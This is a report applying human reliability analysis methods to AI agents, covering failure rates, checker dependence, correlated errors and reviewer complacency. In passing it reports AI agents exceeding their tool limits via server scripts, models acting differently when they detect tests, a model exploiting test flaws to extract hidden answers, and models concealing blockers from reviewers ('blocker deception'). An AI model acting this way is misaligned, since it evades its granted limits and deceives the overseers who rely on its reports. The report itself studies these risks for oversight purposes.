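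Even on those tasks, a tool could be too limited. For example, a tool for creating an incident report might accept only a few of the dozens of fields on the form. A more careful model would not overcome that limit, just as a more careful operator could not start a pump from a control room that has no switch for it. When the researchers replaced the list of tools with a single tool that could send any request to the platform, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 79.2% of all 729 tasks, about the same as the terminal agent.

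**Misleading replies.** ServiceNow lets an administrator act as another user, using data stored in the browser. The terminal agents sent what looked like the right command and received the standard success code, but nothing had changed because they lacked that browser data. All four models failed all ten of these tasks as terminal agents, while web agents succeeded 95% of the time. SPAR-H gives a missing or misleading display a multiplier of 50. The ratio in the table is 20, the highest possible with a normal failure rate of 5%, because a failure rate can't exceed 100%.

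**Record and field values.** Bechard and colleagues created ten versions of each of 33 kinds of ServiceNow task, changing details such as names and dates but not the operation. With Claude Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded 78.7% of the time but completed all ten versions of only 40.6% of the task kinds. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 73.3% and 9.1%. An analyst using THERP would normally treat the ten versions as one task with one error probability.

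Claude Opus 4.6's failures were concentrated in certain kinds of task. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, it would have completed all ten versions of a kind only about 9% of the time. Across the four models, terminal agents completed all ten versions for 69.4% of the kinds of catalogue order and 55.0% of the kinds of form, but for none of the kinds of task that involved reading or calculating a displayed value, such as a figure in a chart. Each version had only one run, so the results can't separate the effect of a version's details from luck.

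### Documentation, context and cost

Giving an AI agent a manual can make it fail more often, whereas in SPAR-H a good written procedure never makes a task harder. When Bechard and colleagues gave terminal agents the platforms' official documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate fell from 73.6% to 67.3% on ServiceNow but rose from 67.6% to 72.3% on ERPNext. ServiceNow's pages mostly explain how to use the website or list every available command, and the agent used up many of its permitted steps reading them. ERPNext's pages describe how to create and manage one type of record at a time, which is closer to what the agent needed.

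Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better on ServiceNow with the documentation than without it. Differences of a few points could be due to chance on tests of this size, but the results don't support applying a single multiplier to the failure rate whenever a system has a manual.

**Long conversations.** A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Vinay describes how the oldest messages drop out when a conversation outgrows this window, and the model continues without them and without any error message. A customer might mention at the start that a parcel arrived damaged, then receive a refusal forty messages later because that detail is gone.

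Vinay names this as a type of failure but doesn't measure how much it raises the failure rate. A company could measure the increase by placing the same refund request at the end of short and long conversations and comparing the failure rates.

**Limits on effort.** The closest human equivalent is available time. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and the software around an agent usually limits its number of steps. In Anthropic's experiments on Terminal-Bench, computing resources changed scores by six points, which shows that such limits can matter. Bechard and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 only at its medium reasoning setting, so their results don't show the effect of more or less reasoning. But they found that agents with both a browser and a terminal often ran out of steps while filtering lists, because they took 30 to 50 steps in the browser to do something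 the terminal could do in a few.

Companies also save money by switching to a weaker model, which is more like changing a worker's experience and training than changing their working conditions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a terminal agent failed 22.5% of the 729 tasks at a cost of 9 cents each. With Gemma-4-31B, a smaller model with openly available weights, it failed 53.9%, or 2.4 times as many, at about 4 cents each.

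### Safeguards and the test itself

A model's failure rate can depend on the instructions, filters and searches its developer builds around it. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on practical questions about voting in the US midterm elections. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

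Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which lets programmers connect their own software to the model. The nonprofit said it found similar results on Claude's website. A model running without some of its safeguards is most like an employee working without the usual supervisor and checklist.

Putting the same questions to both versions in the same week could settle such a dispute. If the safeguards cut the error rate from one in three to one in ten, about 50 questions per version would usually show it. Detecting a fall to one in four would take about 500 per version. The result through the developer interface would still matter to anyone building a voting guide on that interface, because the guide's users would get the version without the safeguards.

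Some restrictions are also weaker than they appear. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the tool-use agents created a script that ran on the company's server and used it to reach data that none of their tools provided. Bechard and colleagues conclude that limiting an agent's account permissions is more effective than limiting its list of tools.

Testing can change the failure rate. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, it will fail more often in use than in testing. Crews in a control-room simulator also know it is a simulation, and may be more alert than on an ordinary night shift.

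Training can make an AI system's failures harder to detect. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer, distinguishes evident failures from hidden ones. For example, a driver notices a flat tyre immediately but may not discover a flat spare until they need it. The engineer argues that training a model to pass tests for deception also rewards it for getting better at deceiving the testers, which turns evident failures into hidden ones. A company can reduce this risk by checking a random sample of the agent's real work, where nothing marks the request as a test.

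### The operational profile

An agent's overall failure rate depends on its operational profile, the mix of tasks and conditions it meets in real use. The overall rate is the average of the failure rates under each condition, weighted by that condition's share of use.

Suppose a refund agent fails on 1% of requests in normal conditions and 20% when the order database returns incomplete records. If incomplete records affect 5% of requests, the overall rate is

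0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%

In a month with 1,000 requests, that means about 20 wrong decisions, and slightly more than half of them come from the 50 requests with incomplete records. Suppose a fault in the database then causes half of all requests to have incomplete records. The overall rate becomes

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%

The agent now makes 105 wrong decisions per 1,000 requests, although it is no worse at either kind of request. A disruption may also increase the number of requests. If the same fault delays deliveries and the company receives 3,000 requests that month, the agent will make 315 wrong decisions.

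Results from Bechard and colleagues show how much the mix of tasks can change the failure rate of real agents. Averaged over the four models, terminal agents failed 3.9% of the time when ordering from ServiceNow's catalogue and 60.9% of the time when reading its dashboards. A company whose requests were 80% orders and 20% dashboard questions would see about 15% of them fail. A company with the reverse proportions would see about 50% fail. The benchmark's own mix of tasks gives 23%, which would be wrong for both companies.

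Keeping a separate failure rate for each condition lets a company recalculate the overall rate when the mix of conditions changes, without repeating the tests. It still has to know the mix, and past records can be misleading about conditions that have rarely occurred. If the company has seen only one serious database fault in five years, it has little basis for estimating how many requests the next one will affect. It can at least calculate the failure rate for a bad month and decide in advance when to switch the agent off.

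### Whether human reliability analysis suits AI

The main argument for using these methods on AI is that repeated testing largely solves the field's shortage of data, which *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2025) still lists as a weakness. At 9 cents a task, a company could run an agent 1,000 times under a new condition for about $90.

Repeated runs could also show how conditions combine. Few methods for estimating human error take this into account, as Groth (2009) noted in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*. Suppose unclear wording doubles an agent's 1% failure rate and an incomplete record triples it. If the effects multiply, the rate with both is 6%. If the increases add, as in IDHEAS-ECA, it is 4%. A thousand runs with both conditions would produce about 60 failures in the first case and about 40 in the second, which is usually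 a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart.

The cost of testing grows quickly as conditions are added. Eight conditions that can each be present or absent have 256 combinations, and 300 runs of each would cost about $6,900 at 9 cents a run. Testing only the normal case, each condition alone and each pair would reduce this to 37 combinations and about $1,000. Repeated testing is harder to afford with more expensive agents. Bechard and colleagues spent about $8,650 on a single pass through all their main tests and decided that repeating everything ten times was not feasible.

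**Models change faster than people.** Analysts still use THERP's figures from 1983, partly because people have changed little since then. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) warn in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence* that an analysis quickly becomes outdated if the AI system continues to learn and change. Replacing the model has a similar effect. When sorting lists in ServiceNow, three of the four models Bechard and colleagues tested scored 12 to 32 points higher as terminal agents than as web agents, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 22 points higher as a web agent. After a company switches models, a condition that used to improve performance could therefore reduce it.

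This is a strong objection to a permanent table of multipliers for AI. It is weaker against listing the important conditions and testing them, because the company can keep the list and rerun the tests after each update.

**Some human factors don't apply to AI agents.** Fatigue has no clear counterpart in an AI agent. If the software clears the conversation between customers, the agent starts the thousandth request of the day from the same point as the first. Agents also have weaknesses that aren't on the lists of human factors, such as following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page.

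Skogstad and colleagues faced a related problem when considering how to assess people who work with AI. Existing methods have fixed categories for tasks and conditions. An analyst could count the AI under ergonomics, complexity or training, or even under teamwork if it seemed more like a colleague than software, but nobody set the values for those categories with AI in mind. The researchers would prefer new categories designed for AI, and suggest that methods based on computer simulation may suit changing systems better than traditional ones.

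**Failures may not be independent.** *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) proposes using THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) to estimate the chance of error by the people who build, install and use AI. It then multiplies the reliability of the data, model, computing hardware, software and people to estimate the reliability of the whole system. If each of these five parts works 99% of the time, the system works about 95% of the time. This calculation assumes the parts fail independently, which, as the paper notes, may be untrue when they are closely connected. Copies of one model also share its faults, so using more of them adds less protection than it seems.

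One example uses incidents from OpenAI's public status page between May and October 2024, such as overloaded servers and login problems. These incidents reasonably measure whether a service is available. But if an AI agent issued a wrong refund, the mistake would never appear on such a page, because the service would have been working normally.

Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Skogstad and colleagues treat the AI system itself as the operator whose error probability an analyst estimates. The experiments by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues and by Bechard and colleagues come closer, although neither group uses the terms of human reliability analysis.

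Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers could make AI safe by adopting the best practices of other engineering professions. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an online essay by a physicist turned AI safety researcher, replies that those practices require engineers to know exactly what a system should do and in which situations. Nobody could write such a description for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that founds and runs companies, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. The essay still calls the practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and concludes that researchers must find some way to apply them.

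The former ExxonMobil engineer also thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for AI that is smarter than people, though some of its concepts remain useful. Engineers in older industries usually have years of failure data and detailed models of what causes accidents, whereas AI companies have benchmarks.

One reader of the AGI essay responded that robust engineering could still make AI highly reliable at much narrower tasks. The essay's author compared this to designing a car for slow driving on a warm, dry indoor track. Such a car might work 99.99% of the time on the track but hardly ever at high speed in cold rain.

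These objections apply less to a refund agent, which has a written policy and works in conditions that the company can mostly list. But the company can measure failure ratios only for conditions it thought to test. If customers start sending photographs of receipts instead of order numbers, ratios for typing errors and slow databases won't predict how often the agent will fail. The company can send such requests to a person until it has tested the agent on them.

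## Errors that accumulate and errors that occur together

The failure rates so far describe tasks short enough to treat as single events. A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail, and companies often respond by having a second system check the first. How often long tasks succeed and how many errors the second system catches both depend on whether errors are independent. If errors cluster in the same few jobs, long tasks succeed more often than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, but the second system catches fewer errors.

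### Why small errors add up

Suppose an agent reconciles a month of refunds with a company's bank records in 100 steps, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100). This result depends on four assumptions, all of which can be false for real agents.

The calculation gives every step the same chance of success. If one step always failed and the other 99 never did, the average success rate per step would still be 99%, but the agent would never finish the job correctly.

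It also treats the steps as independent. Suppose that in nine months out of ten the records are tidy and no step fails, while in the tenth they are messy and each step fails 10% of the time. Steps still succeed 99% of the time on average, but about 90% of jobs succeed, because nearly all the failures occur in jobs where another step has already failed.

The third assumption is that one failed step ruins the job. In the airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues studied, an extra or missing change to a booking usually ruined the job, but errors in gathering information mattered much less.

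Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody repairs a failed step. If the agent notices and corrects a share r of its failures, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − r).

| Share of failed steps repaired | Chance that 100 steps succeed | Chance that 1,000 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Recovering from a failure takes more steps when the agent has to repeat more of its work. If it notices every failure at once but has to restart the whole job, it needs about 173 steps on average to complete a 100-step job. If it saves its progress and repeats only the failed step, it needs about 101. For a 1,000-step job, the figures are about 2.3 million and 1,010. Some steps also can't be repeated safely, such as a payment that the agent can't recall.

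### METR's time horizons

Few real jobs divide into equal steps, so METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent is usually several times faster than the person.

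METR's test suite has about 230 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Specialists did most of them against the clock, and METR estimated the remaining times. Each agent attempts each task several times. In a March analysis, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results, which is equivalent to

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

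| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon divided by 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

The GPT-5 figures appear in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), an online post that relays METR's results. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

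The growth in time horizons is better established than any single horizon estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the same model's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the model had not changed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human task times, as large as the typical spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

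Cheating also makes test results harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how the testers treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

### Ord's half-life model

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. This is the 100-step calculation with minutes in place of steps. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

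0.5^(t/T)

T, the 50% horizon, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. The horizon for any success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Under this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours can achieve 99% success only on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio of 0.25 was close enough to the predicted 0.32 that chance could explain the difference. The ratios for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are further from 0.32.

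METR's method explains part of that gap. Language models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which makes METR's curve shallower, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. As a test, METR replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell to 9 hours, while the 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours, nearly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

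Gus Hamilton, another analyst, then fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the chance of failure per minute to change during a task. For every AI model, that chance fell as the task went on, and Ord accepted that his constant rate was probably wrong. The chance may fall because agents recover from their errors better than Ord assumed. But it would also appear to fall if each task had its own constant rate, because the runs that last longest are mostly on the easier tasks.

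METR's results for GPT-5 show that an agent's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, the agent would solve nearly every task of that length about half the time.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Under Ord's model, the success rate of an agent with GPT-5's 50% horizon would fall from 99% to 86% over that range.

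These disagreements matter most at the success rates that companies usually want. The table applies each curve, starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. The Weibull curve uses a shape parameter of 0.6, typical of the models Hamilton examined.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's constant rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| METR's curve | 25 minutes | about 30 seconds |
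| Weibull curve | 21 minutes | about 7 seconds |

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

Horizons on ordinary work appear to be much shorter than those on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated 80% horizons of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's internal data and 9 minutes from Google's. Extrapolating from METR's results to comparable models gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

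A constant failure rate also fits OpenAI's data poorly. With an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, Ord's model predicts success on about 8% of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's estimate for tasks of two to four hours was 46%. The comparison is rough because Naam adjusted the 16-minute figure, but the gap is large. A company that needs 99% success on ten-minute tasks should therefore test the agent on ten-minute tasks from its own work.

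### When one system checks another

Suppose one AI system, the writer, drafts refund decisions, and a second, the checker, reviews every draft. The writer drafts a wrong decision for 1% of requests. When testers plant wrong drafts for randomly chosen requests, the checker approves 1% of those drafts. Multiplying the two rates gives one approved mistake per 10,000 requests, but this is correct only if the writer's mistakes are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

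Dependence is the degree to which one failure makes another likelier. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, describe three ways it can arise between human actions, and each has a counterpart here:

- The first failure changes the conditions for the second action. The writer might include a persuasive but false summary of the customer's history, which the checker then relies on.
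- Both actions use the same information or the same understanding of the situation. Both systems might read the same outdated policy.
- Both compete for a limited resource. When the order database is overloaded, neither system may get a complete record.

THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that the second action fails given that the first did. In the equations, k is the chance that the second action fails when the first has no influence on it, which here is 0.01.

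| Dependence | Chance that the second action fails after the first fails | Value for the checker | Chance that writer and checker both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Out of a million requests, 100 wrong decisions get past the checker at zero dependence and about 5,000 at high dependence. At complete dependence, every wrong decision gets past it.

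A better checker reduces this risk only slightly. At low dependence, the chance that it misses the writer's mistake can't fall below 1/20, however small k is. Cutting k from 1% to 0.01% makes the checker a hundred times better on planted errors, but the chance that both systems fail falls only from about 0.0006 to 0.0005. Giving the checker a different source of information could help more, because it reduces the dependence.

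### Where THERP's weights come from

All five equations are versions of a + (1 − a)k, where the weight a is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these weights never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years.

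Yang and Park estimated the weights from records of student operators who started up a simulated reactor. Professional operators rarely made mistakes on such a simple simulator, so their runs would have supplied too few failures. For each pair of actions, the researchers counted the trials in which the first action failed (w) and those in which both failed (m). Solving THERP's general equation for the weight gives

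a = (m − wk) / (w(1 − k))

They set k to 0.001, SPAR-H's base value for an action, because they assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in the experiment.

Across the eight reported pairs, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%. Even the lowest is above THERP's weight for moderate dependence. If the 20% weight applied to the refund systems, the checker would miss about 21% of the writer's mistakes, and both systems would fail together on about 0.2% of requests.

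The samples are too small to justify replacing THERP's weights. Each pair had between 12 and 16 trials, and both actions failed in only one or two of them. One estimate of 100% comes from a pair whose first action failed only once, and the second action failed in that trial too. By a standard calculation, the true chance could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. All eight pairs also had at least one joint failure, so they provide little evidence about pairs with weak dependence.

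The researchers also looked for causes of dependence. It was stronger when both actions used the same part of the display, as one might expect. It was also stronger when they involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis are often parts of one continuous task. Yang and Park describe the analysis as preliminary.

THERP's equations can also contradict the probabilities put into them. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives an example in which the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04. Even if the second event happened only after the first, it would follow the first in at most 5.7% of cases (0.04/0.7), but THERP's equation for complete dependence gives 100%. The contradiction disappears if 0.04 is the second event's probability without any influence from the first, which is how Yang and Park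 define k, but that probability is hard to observe.

Herberger and Boring also point out that THERP has no equation for negative dependence. An operator who fails to start one pump may take more care with the next. Similarly, a checker built to catch the writer's most common mistakes might do better on those than on planted errors.

### How a shared cause links two systems

Two systems can fail together even if neither affects the other. *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* (Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh, 2026) models this with a condition that affects two actions, such as a confusing procedure. If the first action fails, the analyst has more reason to think the procedure is confusing, and so raises the estimated chance that the second action will fail too.

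Suppose 1% of refund requests have misleading wording. The writer and checker each fail on half of these and on 0.5% of the rest, so each still fails on about 1% of requests. But about half of the writer's mistakes come from misleading requests, where the checker also fails half the time. The checker therefore misses about 25% of the writer's mistakes, and the two fail on the same request about 0.25% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent.

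An owner of AI systems can avoid much of this estimation by giving the checker the writer's real mistakes and directly measuring how often it approves them. If the checker catches all of 60 mistakes, its miss rate is below 5% with about 95% confidence, by the rule of three. If the writer fails 1% of the time, collecting 60 mistakes takes about 6,000 requests, and somebody has to find those mistakes without relying on the checker.

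### Whether different models make different mistakes

A company might try to reduce shared errors by buying the checker from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that this helps less than one might hope. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time.

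Models from the same developer or with the same design made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers. The 60% figure is how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it can't be used as THERP's weight, which concerns how often the second model is wrong at all. The figure matters most for a checker that compares its own answer with the writer's, because the checker won't detect an error if both give the same wrong answer.

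In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

The working environment can cause very different models to fail in the same way. In Bechard and colleagues' tests, all four models failed all ten tasks in which the software reported success without changing anything. Another model that read the same false report would probably have made the same mistake, but a checker that inspected the record could have caught it.

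### What voting and self-checking add

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer removes errors that vary from run to run. If a model is right 90% of the time and its runs are independent, a majority of three runs is right 97.2% of the time. Voting can't correct an error that the model makes every time.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how this limits the gain from voting. GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks on every run and another third on none, and voting would change nothing on those. On a task it solves 70% of the time, a majority vote over five runs would be right 84% of the time. On a task it solves 30% of the time, voting would lower the success rate to 16% if all the wrong runs gave the same answer. Over a balanced mixture of such tasks, the gains and losses would cancel out.

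Voting works much better when an agent can vote on each small step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one led by a set number of votes. With 20 disks, the solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly.

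If each vote has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and all wrong votes agree, the chance that the wrong answer is first to lead by three votes is

1 / (1 + 99³)

or about one in 970,000. A lead of four reduces it to about one in 96 million. But if one step in a thousand misled the model every time, no amount of voting would get it through a million steps. The puzzle avoids this difficulty because every move follows the same known strategy, which the researchers gave to the model. Most office work has no such strategy.

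Letting several models debate a question seems to add little beyond a majority vote on the answer. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that majority voting accounted for most of the improvement that other researchers had credited to debate.

A model has the same weaknesses when it checks its work as when it produces it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted identical errors into a model's own answer and into the user's message. The models tested often corrected the error in the user's message but left it in their own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this difference, so the models often could have made the correction but did not.

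New information can help more than reviewing the same information again, as feedback did for the agents that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested. For a refund agent, a useful check might compare the payment with the order record, which doesn't depend on how either model read the customer's message. A human reviewer can also bring outside knowledge, though how closely people pay attention depends on how often the system is right.

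### When one fault strikes everywhere

In a common-cause failure, several components fail at once for the same reason, as when a flood disables both a pump and its backup. A widely used AI model can cause such a failure across thousands of companies that have no other connection.

Anthropic reported that in August 2025 it sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, which made the answers worse. In the worst hour, this affected 16% of the model's requests.

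Suppose 1,000 companies use the same refund agent and each handles 1,000 requests a month. On average, 0.1% of decisions are wrong, and each wrong decision costs $150.

| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | About 1,000 wrong decisions | None |
| One month in 100 | About 1,000 wrong decisions | 100,000 wrong decisions |
| Average per month | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost in the worst month | About $150,000 | $15 million |

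In the second column, a faulty update makes 10% of all decisions wrong for one month. A company that tested its agent in any of the other 99 months would find no failures, however many requests it checked.

The same number of errors can also do more harm when they occur together. If the companies have enough staff to correct a total of 2,000 decisions a month, they can keep up with independent errors, but correcting 100,000 that occur at once would take them more than four years.

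Even a weak link between errors matters when the number of decisions is large. For N decisions with failure rate p and correlation c between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures, a measure of how much it typically varies, is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × c))

If a system makes a million decisions with a failure rate of 0.1%, it will fail 1,000 times on average. The standard deviation of the number of failures is about 32 if the errors are independent. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of errors raises it to about 3,200, more than three times the average number of failures.

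Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. Kim and colleagues studied this problem in hiring, where several employers may screen applications with similar models. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is one in ten billion. If they all use one model that treats an application the same way every time, the chance is one in ten, even though each employer's error rate is still 10%.

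A supplier can limit such losses by moving customers to a new version in stages, so that a fault appears at a few companies first. A company can keep the previous version available and cap the total its agent may refund in a day. The $200 limit on each refund would not be enough, because a shared fault could produce thousands of wrong refunds under $200.

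## Why a more reliable system can be less safe under human supervision

A clerk who finds a mistake in one of every ten drafts an AI agent writes has good reason to read each one carefully. If the agent improves until only one draft in fifty is wrong, she may start approving them at a glance, and more wrong decisions could then reach customers than before.

John D. Cook argued in *The valley of medium reliability* (2018) that as many technologies become more reliable, safety can fall before it rises, because people stop preparing for failure while it is still likely enough to hurt them. Satellite navigation was once so poor that drivers treated it as a suggestion. As it improved, it became dangerous because drivers trusted it when they shouldn't have, and further improvement made it safer again. Similarly, people on a flood plain have flood insurance because their mortgage lenders require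 it, while people in places that could flood but haven't yet often go without.

Cook offers these as illustrations and gives no data. The flood example also suggests that preparation matters more than reliability, because the lender's rule protects people whatever they believe about the risk.

A more reliable AI system can be less safe under human review if people check its work less as failures become rare, hand over more work to it, and find the remaining failures harder to notice.

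### How many errors get past the reviewer

If p is the agent's failure rate and m is the share of failures the reviewer misses, the rate of uncaught failures per task is p × m. The figures below are invented.

| Agent's failure rate (p) | Share of failures missed (m) | Uncaught failures (p × m) | Uncaught failures in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 100 |
| 2% | 70% | 1.4% | 140 |
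| 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% | about 10 |

From the first row to the second, the agent's failure rate falls by a factor of five, but the share of failures the reviewer misses rises by a factor of seven, so more failures get through. In general, a more reliable agent leads to more uncaught failures only if m grows by a larger factor than p shrinks. If p halves, for example, m has to more than double.

Because m can't exceed 100%, any agent that fails on less than 1% of requests is safer than the agent in the first row, even if nobody reads its drafts. The valley in this example can therefore only lie between failure rates of 1% and 10%. It would be narrower with a worse reviewer. If the clerk had missed half of the first agent's mistakes, 5% of its decisions would have been wrong after review, and only agents with failure rates between 5% and 10% could do more harm.

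**Handing over more work** raises the total number of failures without changing the rate. The company in the third row would have more failures than the company in the first only if it processed more than ten times as many requests. It might also let the agent approve larger refunds, which would make each mistake more expensive. But if people would otherwise have handled the extra requests, they would have got some wrong too, so a higher total doesn't by itself show that the company is worse off.

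When an update leaves only **harder failures**, the reviewer misses a larger share of them, but fewer can get through overall. Suppose 9% of drafts contain an obvious mistake, which the clerk misses 5% of the time, and 1% contain a subtle one, which she misses 80% of the time. After review, 1.25% of decisions are wrong. If an update removes every obvious mistake, her overall miss rate jumps from 12.5% to 80%, but only 0.8% of decisions are wrong. A high miss rate is thus weak evidence that a more reliable system has become less safe. Uncaught failures rise only if she pays less attention than before or the new version makes mistakes that are harder to spot than the ones they replace.

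OpenAI reported a change of the latter kind in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section on "blocker deception".

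Suppose a refund agent can't open the delivery record and drafts a refusal anyway. If the draft mentions the problem, the clerk will probably look up the record herself. If it doesn't, the draft looks like any other. The agent fails equally often in both cases, but the clerk misses many more of the failures in the second. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced how often it failed to mention such problems. A company that uses the models in its own software would have to test whether similar instructions work there.

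### Whether people check less when failures are rare

Automation complacency is people's tendency to check a system less when it is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on it and concluded that it appears when several tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it.

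Workload affects how well people notice an automatic system's failures. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people in a simulated cockpit steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures than people whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, people noticed failures very well with both kinds of system. A clerk who only reviews drafts may therefore stay more alert than one who also answers the phone.

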